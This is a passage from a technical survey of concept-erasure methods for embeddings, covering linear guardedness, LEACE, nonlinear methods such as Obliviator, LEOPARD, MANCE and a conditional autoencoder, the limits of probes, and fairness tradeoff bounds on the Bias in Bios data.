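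Finally, guardedness implies zero covariance. Logistic regression turns a score $s$ into a probability $\sigma(s)$, and the slope of its loss with respect to the score is $\sigma(s)-Z$. The best constant prediction has $w=0$ and $\sigma(b)=p$. Starting from there, the slope of the expected loss with respect to $w$ is

$$E[(p-Z)X] = -\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$$

If the covariance isn't zero, moving $w$ a small step along it gives a linear predictor with lower loss than the constant predictor. Guardedness rules this out, so the covariance must be zero.

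When the attribute has more than two categories, the argument uses a separate 0/1 column for each. For a numerical attribute such as age, zero covariance still means that linear regression cannot predict it better than a constant does under squared-error loss.

The restriction to convex losses matters because a linear classifier can still predict gender better than chance from an embedding that linearly guards it. If three men are at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and three women are at 1, 1 and −2, both averages are 0, so the embedding linearly guards gender. Yet the rule "positive means woman" classifies four of the six correctly. The theorem allows this because the number of mistakes is not a convex loss. Logistic regression wouldn't find the rule, since its best weight here is zero, but a direct search for a good threshold would. Ravfogel and colleagues had defined guarding in terms of accuracy,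 and equal averages do not guarantee that stronger property. They don't guarantee demographic parity either, since the rule gives a positive decision to two thirds of the women and one third of the men.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that the guarantee holds only for the data used to calculate the edit. The averages will differ slightly in new data. The edit guarantees that an optimally trained linear probe scores at chance on the original data, so testing on that data provides no evidence about how the edit will perform on other data.

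Replacing $x$ by $Px+b$ changes the covariance with the attribute from $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to $P\Sigma_{XZ}$, so by the theorem this edit works if $P\Sigma_{XZ}=0$. Mean projection meets this condition for two groups, and SAL meets it if it removes every direction that covaries with the attribute. INLP needs many rounds because it instead removes the direction of the classifier's weights $w_1$, which rarely matches $\mu_1-\mu_0$, so some of the difference between the means usually remains after each round.

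When SAL removed one direction from the GloVe embeddings, it had no effect on a linear classifier, but removing a second reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50.2%. This seems odd, because the difference between two averages is a single direction, so removing one should have been enough. The embeddings had probably not been centred (shifted so that their average is zero), in which case the first direction would mostly reflect the overall average.

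### The smallest edit

Since many edits achieve linear guardedness, Belrose and colleagues looked for the one that changes the embeddings least. Their answer is *least-squares concept erasure*, or LEACE:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}\,W\,(x-E[X])$$

The matrix $W$ *whitens* the embeddings. Embeddings usually vary more in some directions than in others, and their coordinates are correlated. Whitening stretches and squeezes the cloud of points until it has a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. The orthogonal projection $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ then keeps only the part of each whitened embedding that lies in the directions that covary with the attribute. $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening of this part, and the formula subtracts the result from the original embedding. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that if the data are already white and centred and the attribute has two values, LEACE just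 projects out one direction.

For an attribute with a single covariance direction $c$, and embeddings with mean $\mu$ and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - c\,\frac{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c}$$

A two-dimensional example shows what whitening gains. Suppose the embeddings are centred, the attribute $z$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and

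$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad c=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

Only the first coordinate covaries with the attribute, but the two coordinates are correlated with each other. An orthogonal projection sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(0,x_2)$. The mean squared change is the variance of $x_1$, which is 2.

For LEACE, $c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}$ is (2/3, −1/3) and $c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c$ is 2/3, so the formula subtracts $x_1 - x_2/2$ from the first coordinate. The result is $(x_2/2,\,x_2)$. The mean squared change is the variance of $x_1-x_2/2$:

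$$2 - 2\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac14\cdot 2 = 1.5$$

Both edits remove the covariance, because both results depend only on $x_2$, which has no covariance with the attribute. $x_2$ contains some information about $x_1$, and the best linear guess of $x_1$ from $x_2$ is $x_2/2$. LEACE sets the first coordinate to this guess instead of zero.

INLP does badly here. If it uses least-squares classifiers, the first one has weights along (2, −1). Projecting out this direction leaves a covariance of (0.2, 0.4) with the attribute, so INLP needs a second round, which deletes everything left.

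At the other extreme, an edit that uses each input's attribute can do better than LEACE. Belrose and colleagues call this Oracle LEACE. It subtracts from each embedding only the part that the attribute predicts, which here is $z$ in the first coordinate. However, it needs a label for every new input.

| Edit | $(x_1,x_2)$ becomes | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | $(0,\,0)$ | 4 |
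| Orthogonal projection (SAL, mean projection) | $(0,\,x_2)$ | 2 |
| LEACE | $(x_2/2,\,x_2)$ | 1.5 |
| Oracle LEACE | $(x_1-z,\,x_2)$ | 1 |

Whether the smaller change is useful depends on how the embeddings are used. A linear classifier trained on $(0,x_2)$ can make any prediction that one trained on $(x_2/2,x_2)$ can, because both inputs depend only on $x_2$. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves more generally that if two projections remove the same directions, linear classifiers retrained on their outputs make identical predictions, as long as the training has a unique solution and no penalty on large weights. So LEACE has no advantage over SAL when the classifier is retrained under these conditions.

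The difference can be large when the rest of the network stays frozen. Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from the input to every layer of several language models. They worked from the first layer to the last, because editing one layer changes the embeddings that reach the next. LLaMA-7B's prediction loss was 0.69 bits per byte, both without edits and with random directions removed. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting with word frequencies alone. An experimenter who used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

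These experiments also showed that LEACE can cause problems by lengthening vectors, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the example above, LEACE sends (0, 2) to (1, 2). In some models, vectors grew so much over many layers that the outputs became invalid. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection wherever LEACE increased the total variance. Any blend of two edits that remove the covariance also removes it, so linear classifiers still can't recover the attribute.

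### Results on the biographies

The table compares these methods on the biography task, Bias in Bios. The gap is the root-mean-square difference in true positive rate over the 28 professions, so lower is better.

| Method and source | Embedding | Profession accuracy, before → after | Gap in points, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (Ravfogel and colleagues) | Word counts | 78.2% → 80.1% | 20.3 → 12.4 |
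| INLP (Ravfogel and colleagues) | Summed word embeddings | 78.1% → 73.0% | 18.4 → 8.9 |
| INLP (Ravfogel and colleagues) | BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 18.4 → 9.5 |
| INLP (Shao and colleagues) | BERT | 80% → 69% | 21 → 6 |
| SAL, two directions (Shao and colleagues) | BERT | 80% → 78% | 21 → 9 |
| LEACE, classifier not retrained (Belrose and colleagues) | BERT | 79.3% → 77.3% | 19.8 → 8.4 |
| LEACE, classifier retrained (Belrose and colleagues) | BERT | 79.3% → 78.1% | 19.8 → 15.8 |

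INLP halved the gap for BERT embeddings but lowered accuracy by almost six points. It also weakened the correlation between a profession's gender balance and its gap, from 0.896 to 0.425 for summed word embeddings. De-Arteaga and colleagues had reduced that correlation only to 0.71 by deleting names and pronouns from the text. LEACE lowered accuracy by just two points and reduced the gap slightly more than INLP did. It was also the only method in the LEACE paper's comparison to reduce a linear gender classifier to chance with a small edit, although R-LACE came close and took about a hundred times as long.

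The last row matters most for making decisions fairer. Retraining the profession classifier on the LEACE embeddings raised accuracy by 0.8 points but undid about two thirds of the improvement in the gap. The gap could return even though gender was still linearly guarded, because LEACE only makes the average embedding of all men equal to that of all women. The true-positive-rate gap compares men and women within a profession, such as male and female surgeons, and their averages can still differ. Ravfogel and colleagues also retrained their classifier and kept a smaller gap, perhaps because they had trained each gender classifier within a single profession. The experiments differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

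These figures are now mainly of historical interest because newer methods are also meant to stop nonlinear probes from recovering the attribute, a harder test than any in the table. Simai and colleagues, whose method uses no profession labels, report about 74% profession accuracy with gender accuracy down to around 56%. At the same gender accuracy, the nonlinear method in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) kept only about 56% profession accuracy without profession labels and 61% with them.

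Later work uses LEACE as a component or a starting point. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) applies a version of it before a nonlinear stage, because approximately matching the groups' distributions does not guarantee equal averages. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to remove information about language and source from document embeddings. Two variants take the task label into account. SPLICE, by Holstege and colleagues, preserves the embedding's covariance with the task label, and TC-LEACE, by He and colleagues, equalises the group averages separately for each value of that label.

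## Removing an attribute from the view of every classifier

Suppose an embedding is a single number, with two men at −1 and 1 and two women at −3 and 3. Both groups average 0, so the embedding linearly guards gender and LEACE leaves it unchanged. A single threshold classifies at most three of the four people correctly. But a classifier that squares the number gets 1 for both men and 9 for both women, so it can classify all four correctly.

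Real embeddings have the same weakness. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, a neural network predicted gender from BERT embeddings of biographies with 99.4% accuracy before LEACE and 98.6% after. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured how much of the leftover information comes from unequal spread. They erased three attributes from the embeddings of 13 language models: the gender of a biography's subject, the safety of a chatbot's reply, and sycophancy. After applying LEACE, they removed the two directions along which the groups' covariances differed most. The table gives the average accuracy of neural probes at each stage.

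| Attribute | Guessing | After LEACE | After removing two more directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |

Differences in spread between the groups explain nearly all of the information about sycophancy that the probes could still recover, but only about a quarter of the information about gender. The rest involves more complicated differences between the groups.

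To hide an attribute from every classifier, an edit has to equalise the groups' entire distributions. *Nonlinear guardedness* means that the edited embedding $V$ is statistically independent of the attribute $A$:

$$p(v \mid a)=p(v)\quad\text{for all } v \text{ and } a$$

Linear guardedness requires each coordinate to have the same average in every group. Independence requires every function of the coordinates, including squares and products, to have the same average in every group, so no classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess.

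An edit that sends every input to the same point achieves independence but erases all the other information, which is harder to keep. In the example, replacing each number with its sign puts one man and one woman at −1 and the other two people at 1. This hides gender completely but still shows which side of zero each person was on. No linear edit can do this, because multiplying all the numbers by a constant leaves a difference in spread unless the constant is zero, in which case all the information is lost.

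### Adversarial training and kernels

Adversarial training pursues independence with two networks. An encoder produces the embedding, while an adversary tries to predict the attribute from it. The encoder's loss falls when it does its task well and when the adversary does badly:

$$L_{\text{encoder}} = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,L_{\text{adversary}}$$

If no adversary could extract any information about the attribute from an embedding, the embedding would be independent of the attribute. In practice, the encoder trains against one adversary network of fixed size, which has to keep relearning as the embedding changes.

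Elazar and Goldberg added an adversary to their tweet classifier, and the adversary's accuracy at predicting race fell to about chance during training. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its embeddings, and this classifier predicted race substantially better than chance. The embeddings still contained information about race that the adversary could not detect. For this reason, later studies train new probes after the edit, and several newer methods do not use an adversary.

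Another approach turns the nonlinear problem into a linear one by replacing the embedding $v$ with a list of functions of it, such as $(v, v^2)$, and applying linear erasure to the list. In the opening example, a linear classifier on this list can separate the men from the women, and equalising the groups' average lists prevents this. A *kernel* is a function that computes dot products between such lists without writing them out, so the lists can be infinitely long. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* used kernels to extend R-LACE, and Shao and colleagues did the same for SAL.

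*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* points out that this protects only against linear classifiers on the chosen list. Suppose the women's values of $v$ are −1 and 1, and the men's are −√2, 0, 0 and √2. In both groups $v$ averages 0 and $v^2$ averages 1, so linear erasure on $(v, v^2)$ changes nothing. But $v^2$ is 1 for every woman and either 0 or 2 for every man, so a classifier that checks whether $v^2$ is close to 1 is always right. A longer list doesn't solve the problem in general. After the projection, the edited lists need not correspond to any actual embedding, and two groups of lists can have equal averages but still differ in other ways.

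FaRM (2022) and KRaM (2023) borrow from rate-distortion theory, which studies how many bits it takes to store data to a given precision. Widely scattered vectors take more bits than tightly clustered ones. Both methods train a network to scatter the embeddings within each group, and KRaM measures the scatter with a kernel. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* argues that both methods learn invertible functions, which cannot erase anything and only become nearly non-invertible through training. In its experiments on the biographies, FaRM reduced gender accuracy to 58.8% and KRaM to 56.4%, compared with 53.5% for guessing. But profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 55.6% with FaRM and 51.4% with KRaM.

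### Obliviator

Obliviator replaces the adversary with a formula for dependence, the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC). The formula compares similarities between embeddings with similarities between attributes. Obliviator measures the similarity of two embeddings with the Gaussian kernel

$$k(v,v')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert v-v'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. For $n$ inputs, let $K$ be the table of similarities between embeddings and $L$ the table of similarities between attributes (1 for the same value, 0 otherwise). The estimate is

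$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

where the matrix $H$ subtracts averages. For two groups of equal size, this simplifies to

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\tfrac18\left(\bar k_{MM}+\bar k_{WW}-2\,\bar k_{MW}\right)$$

where $\bar k_{MM}$ is the average similarity between men, $\bar k_{WW}$ between women, and $\bar k_{MW}$ between a man and a woman. In the opening example with $\sigma^2=2$, these averages are 0.68, 0.50 and 0.19, so HSIC is about 0.10 even though the covariance is zero. After replacing the numbers with their signs, all three averages are equal and HSIC is zero.

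HSIC with a Gaussian kernel, computed over the full distribution, is zero exactly when the embedding and the attribute are independent. Obliviator edits the embedding before applying the kernel, so it compares the features of actual embeddings and avoids the problem with kernel erasure.

Each round of Obliviator has two steps. The first trains a small network to produce an embedding $V$ that minimises

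$$\mathrm{HSIC}(V,A)-\tau_1\mathrm{HSIC}(V,X)-\tau_2\mathrm{HSIC}(V,X_i)-\tau_3\mathrm{HSIC}(V,Y)$$

$X$ is the original embedding, $X_i$ is the input to the current round, and $Y$ is the task label. The first term removes the attribute, and the others preserve the information the new embedding shares with $X$, $X_i$ and $Y$. When there are no task labels, Obliviator drops the last term.

The second step selects the functions of $V$ that covary most strongly with $X$, $X_i$ and, if available, $Y$, while having zero covariance with the attribute. Their values become the input to the next round, which makes the useful information easier for the next network to extract. In an experiment with a single network and no such loop, gender and profession accuracy both fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before erasure was complete.

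Every round produces a usable embedding, so one can plot task accuracy against leakage to see how much accuracy falls with each further reduction in leakage. The last part of erasure is the slowest. On BERT embeddings of biographies, without profession labels, Obliviator took 22 seconds to bring gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to bring it from 60% to the level of guessing. Erasure reduced profession accuracy less on LLaMA and DeepSeek embeddings than on BERT embeddings.

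### LEOPARD

LEOPARD, the method of *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, differs from Obliviator mainly in allowing only an orthogonal projection as the edit. The two methods measure dependence in nearly the same way. LEOPARD minimises the *maximum mean discrepancy* between the groups, and the square of this discrepancy is the bracketed expression in the two-group formula above, apart from a small correction for finite samples.

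The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. LEOPARD then learns a matrix $U$ with that many columns and uses $P=UU^{\top}$ as the edit. A penalty keeps the columns close to perpendicular and of length 1, and after training the method replaces $P$ with the nearest exact projection. The better version runs LEACE first. With it, the number of dimensions kept controls the balance between erasure and utility:

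| Dimensions kept, of 768 | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (unedited) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 750 | 97.1% | 79.1% |
| 500 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| 350 | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Gender is evidently spread over hundreds of dimensions, and deleting them also deletes information about professions. Taking the sign in the opening example removed the difference in spread and kept the rest, which a projection cannot do. This limitation is clearer when removing race from tweet embeddings. LEOPARD had to reduce the embeddings from 300 dimensions to 15 to bring race accuracy down to 57.2%, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. The nonlinear methods FaRM and KRaM both lowered race accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%.

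### MANCE

Avitan and colleagues use probes again, but restrict where an edit can move an embedding. They hypothesize that embeddings of natural inputs lie near a curved surface, or *manifold*, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If so, an edit that stays on the surface should damage other information less. For the sycophancy data, they estimate that the surface has only 34 to 53 dimensions, while the embeddings have hundreds or thousands.

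Their method, MANCE, repeats four steps for 60 rounds:

1. Train a neural probe to predict the attribute, and compute its gradient at each embedding, which is the direction in which a small move changes the prediction most. To save time, MANCE retrains the probe only every eight rounds.
2. Find the nearest unedited embeddings and the main directions in which they vary. These approximate the surface around the point.
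3. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies along these directions, giving more weight to those in which the neighbours vary more.
4. Subtract a multiple of the embedding's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most. Unlike Obliviator, MANCE keeps the number of coordinates fixed, so one can put the edited embedding back into the language model.

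Avitan and colleagues tested it in 119 settings. In 39 of these, they paired each of the 13 language models with each of the three attributes described above. The other 80 use CLIP embeddings of CelebA photographs. They erased each of the 40 facial attributes twice, once while trying to preserve the five attributes most correlated with it and once while trying to preserve the five least correlated. They limited how much accuracy could fall on the preserved attributes and reported the lowest leakage each method achieved within that limit.

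In the text settings where MANCE++ stayed within a limit of three percentage points, it left no leakage on average. It brought 32 of the 39 settings to within half a point of guessing, compared with 13 for Obliviator. The difference was largest for gender, where MANCE++ reached the level of guessing for 12 of the 13 models with a limit of five points, and Obliviator for none. On photographs, when the most correlated attributes had to be preserved, MANCE++ stayed within a three-point limit for 34 of the 40 attributes and Obliviator for 15.

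There are three reasons to discount this lead. Obliviator has to estimate HSIC from data, and each text setting provided only 7,200 training examples, compared with about 260,000 in the usual split of the biographies. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about Obliviator. One table shows 13 text settings within a limit of one point, all without leakage, while another shows all 39 within the same limit, with an average leakage of 4.3 points. Finally, Avitan and colleagues selected the best round using the same test data on which they reported leakage, which favours any method with many rounds to choose from.

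The evidence for the manifold hypothesis is weaker than the main result. In the main comparison, a version of MANCE++ that followed the full gradient left between 6 and 10 points of leakage. But this version also replaced the separate step limit for each embedding with a single shared multiplier, set to the average that MANCE++ had used. The distance an embedding moves depends on both this multiplier and the size of the component being subtracted, so the same multiplier can move embeddings different distances. Some of the leakage may have come from steps that were too long.

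### The conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues also use HSIC to remove the attribute, but they preserve other information by requiring that a second network can reconstruct the original embedding. An encoder $e$ converts the embedding into 512 numbers. A decoder $d$ receives these numbers and the true value of the attribute, and tries to rebuild the original. Training minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl\lVert x_i-d(e(x_i),a_i)\bigr\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(X),A)$$

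Since the decoder is given the attribute directly, the encoder can leave it out without making reconstruction harder. In the opening example, the encoder can output the sign, and the decoder can multiply it by 1 for men and 3 for women. Both terms are then zero. The encoder's output is the edited embedding, and the decoder is also useful for steering.

The accompanying theorem assumes that the original embedding is $X=f(U,A)$, where $U$ is all the remaining content, $f$ never gives the same result for two different inputs, and $U$ is independent of $A$. If reconstruction is perfect and $V=e(X)$ is independent of $A$, then

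$$I(X;V)=H(X\mid A)=H(U)$$

and no other function of $X$ that is independent of $A$ has more information about $X$. Here $H$ is *entropy*, the average number of bits needed to specify a quantity.

The proof is short. Because $V$ depends only on $X$, also knowing $A$ adds nothing, so $I(X;V)=I(X,A;V)$. Splitting this into two parts gives

$$I(X;V)=I(A;V)+I(X;V\mid A)=0+H(X\mid A)-H(X\mid V,A)$$

The last term is at least zero, so the largest possible value is $H(X\mid A)$, which is reached when the decoder can reconstruct $X$ perfectly from $V$ and $A$. For a fixed attribute value, $X$ and $U$ determine each other, and $U$ is independent of $A$, so $H(X\mid A)=H(U)$.

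The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach the perfect outcome it describes. Its independence assumption also fails for the biographies, because professions differ in their share of women. An embedding that determines someone's profession therefore cannot be independent of gender.

To test what happens when the assumption fails, Simai and colleagues ran a small simulation with three content coordinates and a four-valued attribute, varying how strongly the attribute depended on the first coordinate. A neural probe's accuracy at predicting the attribute stayed near the 25% expected from guessing at every level of dependence. The first coordinate became gradually harder to recover as the dependence grew, but the other two remained almost perfectly recoverable.

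An encoder can also preserve information without keeping it usable. In the opening example, it could output the sign for men and the opposite sign for women. The output would still be independent of gender, and the decoder, which is given the gender, could still rebuild every number. All the theorem's conditions would hold, but a classifier that isn't given the gender could no longer determine which side of zero anyone was on. Simai and colleagues rule out such swaps by assuming that no rearrangement of the content values leaves their probabilities unchanged, but they make this assumption only for their result on steering. The profession results below suggest that trained encoders do not scramble content this badly.

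The autoencoder outperforms Obliviator on embeddings from three other language models as well as BERT. The next table compares their profession accuracy at similar levels of gender accuracy, where guessing gender would be 53.7% accurate.

| Embeddings | Gender accuracy | Autoencoder | Obliviator, without and with profession labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | between 56% and 65% |
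| DeepSeek | about 57% | about 76% | between 50% and 70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | about 81% | between 66% and 74% |

The autoencoder also took less time on BERT embeddings, about 549 seconds against about 1,506 for 15 rounds of Obliviator without labels. In the LLaMA row, erasure is only partial, since gender accuracy is still nine points above guessing.

### What a probe can certify

A successful probe proves that an attribute is still present, but the attribute may remain even when a probe fails to detect it. In the Obliviator experiments, neural probes predicted gender no better than chance after an edit by a single network with four hidden layers. A support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which classifies points mainly by their close neighbours, reached about 80%. When the experimenters reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the neural probes, these did about as well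 as the support vector machine, which showed that the edit had not removed the information. The Obliviator paper therefore reports the best result from ten probes of two kinds. It also checks whether a large probe can fit its training data, since failure to do so is better evidence that the groups overlap.

Something similar seems to have happened with MANCE's probes, which had 128 hidden units and trained for at most 200 steps. For Gemma-3-12B, the probe's gender accuracy after LEACE was 53.9%, the same as guessing, but it rose to 60.6% after two more directions were removed. Removing directions cannot add information about gender, so the first probe must have missed some.

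Accuracy can also miss information that remains in the embeddings. Suppose 63% of the tweets in a dataset are in standard English, and the edited embeddings form two equally large clusters in which 75% and 51% of the tweets are standard. The best guess is "standard" in both clusters, so even the best possible probe scores 63%, the same as if the embeddings contained no information about dialect.

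Simai and colleagues supplemented their probes with a direct test of independence. They computed HSIC between the edited embeddings and the race labels on new data, then shuffled the labels 500 times and recomputed it. If the original value is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects independence. They repeated this on 20 separate samples of each size from two DIAL datasets, one labelled for sentiment and the other for whether a tweet mentions another user:

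| Dataset | Rejections with 1,000 tweets | With 2,000 | With 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Sentiment | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the embeddings were independent of race, about one test in 20 would reject independence by chance. The edited embeddings therefore still depend on race, but so weakly that detecting the dependence takes thousands of tweets. With unedited BERT embeddings, 1,000 tweets were enough every time. On the sentiment data, three other kinds of probe had scored within about one point of always giving the most common answer, so erasure would have seemed complete from the probes alone. Simai and colleagues report this test only for the tweets, so the result for gender in the biographies is unknown.

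### Comparing the claims

The papers on LEOPARD, Obliviator, MANCE and the conditional autoencoder all claim the best results so far. All but MANCE have results for BERT embeddings of the biographies, and these are the closest to a common test:

| Method | Source of the figures | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRaM | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* | 55.9% | 65.5% |
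| Obliviator, without profession labels | Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

LEOPARD's reported figures are better than those of both versions of Obliviator, but the methods were tested differently. The LEOPARD figures are averages over five runs of the standard neural network in the scikit-learn software library. Simai and colleagues trained their five-layer probe three times and counted the most successful attempt, so the same 56% is harder to reach in their test. When they ran LEOPARD themselves, its results fell below the autoencoder's curve.

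Simai and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and reported the seed with the best balance between erasure and utility, while the Obliviator paper reports the worst of its runs. This may help explain why the two papers' results for DeepSeek differ. The Obliviator paper reports only a mild loss of profession accuracy when labels are available, whereas Simai and colleagues found an accuracy of at most about 70%, compared with nearly 85% for the unedited embeddings.

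Still, Simai and colleagues applied the same rules to every method they ran, and a lead of 13 points over Obliviator with labels is probably too large to come from random seeds. The lead also held when the probe was a support vector machine, which predicted gender from the autoencoder's embeddings with 54.3% accuracy and profession with 75.4%. On this benchmark, the evidence is strongest for the autoencoder.

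MANCE++ is harder to rank because neither paper tests the other's method. Its reported gender results are better: on average, probes predict gender no better than guessing, and profession accuracy falls by only 1.4 points. But it is hard to believe that the embeddings contain so little gender information. Most nurses are women, so anyone who can still recognise nurses in the edited embeddings can predict gender better than chance by guessing "woman" for each of them. The most likely explanation is that the probes were too weak to detect the remaining information. Running the five-layer probe and the independence test on MANCE++ embeddings would show how much of its advantage is real.

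## What is lost when attribute and task are correlated

As with the nurses, erasing an attribute completely also removes information about the task whenever the two are correlated. An invented dataset of eight equally common biographies illustrates this loss. Four are of men, three surgeons and one nurse, and four are of women, one surgeon and three nurses.

### How much of the embedding can survive

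*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that at most $H(X\mid A)$ bits can remain after perfect erasure, where $H(X\mid A)$ is the information left in the original embedding $X$ once the attribute $A$ is known. For example, eight equally likely embeddings carry 3 bits of information, since three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any one of them. If four belong to each of two genders, knowing the gender leaves four candidates, or 2 bits, so an edit that hides gender completely keeps at most 2 of the 3 bits.

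The derivation follows the same steps as the proof for the conditional autoencoder of Simai and colleagues. Because the edit uses only $X$, the information that the edited embedding $V$ has about $X$ is $I(V;A)+I(V;X\mid A)$. The last term cannot exceed $H(X\mid A)$, so

$$I(V;X)\le I(V;A)+H(X\mid A)$$

Perfect erasure means $I(V;A)=0$, which gives the bound. The inequality also sets a minimum leak for partial erasure. In the example, an edit that keeps 2.4 bits must leak at least 0.4 bits about gender. An edit reaches this minimum if it keeps the 2 bits that perfect erasure allows and reveals the gender in a random 40% of cases.

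The paper assumes that the edit has access to the embedding but not to the attribute, that there are finitely many possible embeddings before and after the edit, that the attribute has finitely many values, that no embedding occurs in more than one group, and that there are more embeddings than attribute values. The derivation needs only the first assumption and finite entropies. The paper uses the others to show that some edit erases the attribute without erasing everything else, and to construct such edits. Assuming finitely many embeddings is reasonable for a fixed vocabulary of words but is an idealisation for most other data.

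An edit reaches the bound when $V$ and $A$ together determine $X$. In the example, one can pair each man with a woman and give both the same new embedding. All four pairs are equally likely for men and for women, so the new embedding hides gender. However, anyone who knows both the new embedding and the gender can identify the biography.

A fixed edit, meaning one without randomness, can reach the bound only if each group has the same number of embeddings with the same probabilities in some order. *Fundamental Limits* states that the bound is otherwise out of reach, but this is too strong, because a random edit can still reach it. Suppose there are two equally likely men and four equally likely women, and each gender makes up half of the data. Then the bound, $H(X\mid A)$, is 1.5 bits. A fixed edit has to merge the women into two pairs and keeps only 1 bit. A random edit can give each woman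 her own value from 1 to 4, send the first man to 1 or 2 by a coin flip, and send the second man to 3 or 4 in the same way. The four values are equally likely for both genders, and the value and the gender together identify the person, so this edit keeps all 1.5 bits.

Perfect erasure has to remove $I(X;A)$ bits, which is at most one bit for an attribute with two values. This loss can look harmless. If each of the 397,340 biographies in Bias in Bios had its own embedding and all were equally likely, the embeddings would carry 18.6 bits, and erasing gender would have to remove at most one of them.

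However, the bound does not distinguish useful bits from useless ones. The best pairing of the eight biographies puts the female surgeon with a male surgeon and the male nurse with a female nurse, leaving two pairs that each contain a male surgeon and a female nurse. A profession classifier can then be right about both people in the first two pairs and one person in each of the others, so its accuracy is 75%. If the female surgeon is instead paired with the male nurse, every pair contains one surgeon and one nurse, and accuracy falls to 50%, even though this edit also hides gender and keeps exactly 2 bits.

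The edits in *Fundamental Limits* ignore task labels by design, so they do not favour the better pairing. They reached the bound on synthetic three-dimensional embeddings whose groups had matching probabilities. On the same data, INLP and LEACE leaked the attribute, while the nonlinear methods FaRM and KRaM lost much of the other information. For real embeddings, the method has to estimate the groups' distributions from samples. It erased gender from GloVe word embeddings better than the other methods, but preserved about as much other information as FaRM and KRaM did.

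### The cost in classification errors

The 75% in the example is the best any method could do. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates on the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' *base rates*, the true shares of positive labels. The bound applies to every perfectly erased embedding, because any decision based only on an embedding that is independent of gender satisfies demographic parity.

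The proof is short. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the base rates, and let $q$ be the share of each group that the classifier labels positive. To label a share $q$ of a group positive when the true share is $p_0$, the classifier has to be wrong about at least $|p_0-q|$ of the group. Adding the two groups gives

$$\mathrm{Err}_0+\mathrm{Err}_1\ge|p_0-q|+|p_1-q|\ge|p_0-p_1|$$

In the example, 75% of the men and 25% of the women are surgeons, so under exact demographic parity the error rates for the two groups add up to at least 50 percentage points. Because the groups are the same size, the overall error is at least 25%. If parity is only approximate, the lower bound on the sum of the two error rates falls by the demographic parity gap.

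The bound can be severe in real data. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023) reports that 66% of the women in CelebA wear heavy makeup, compared with 0.28% of the men. A makeup detector that satisfied demographic parity would therefore be wrong about at least roughly a third of the women or a third of the men.

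Zhao and Gordon also trained networks on the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. This was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. They added an adversary trained to predict gender from the network's last hidden layer, and varied the adversary's weight in the training loss.

| Weight of adversary | Overall error | Men's and women's error rates, added | Difference between the two rates | Demographic parity gap |
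|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 11.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

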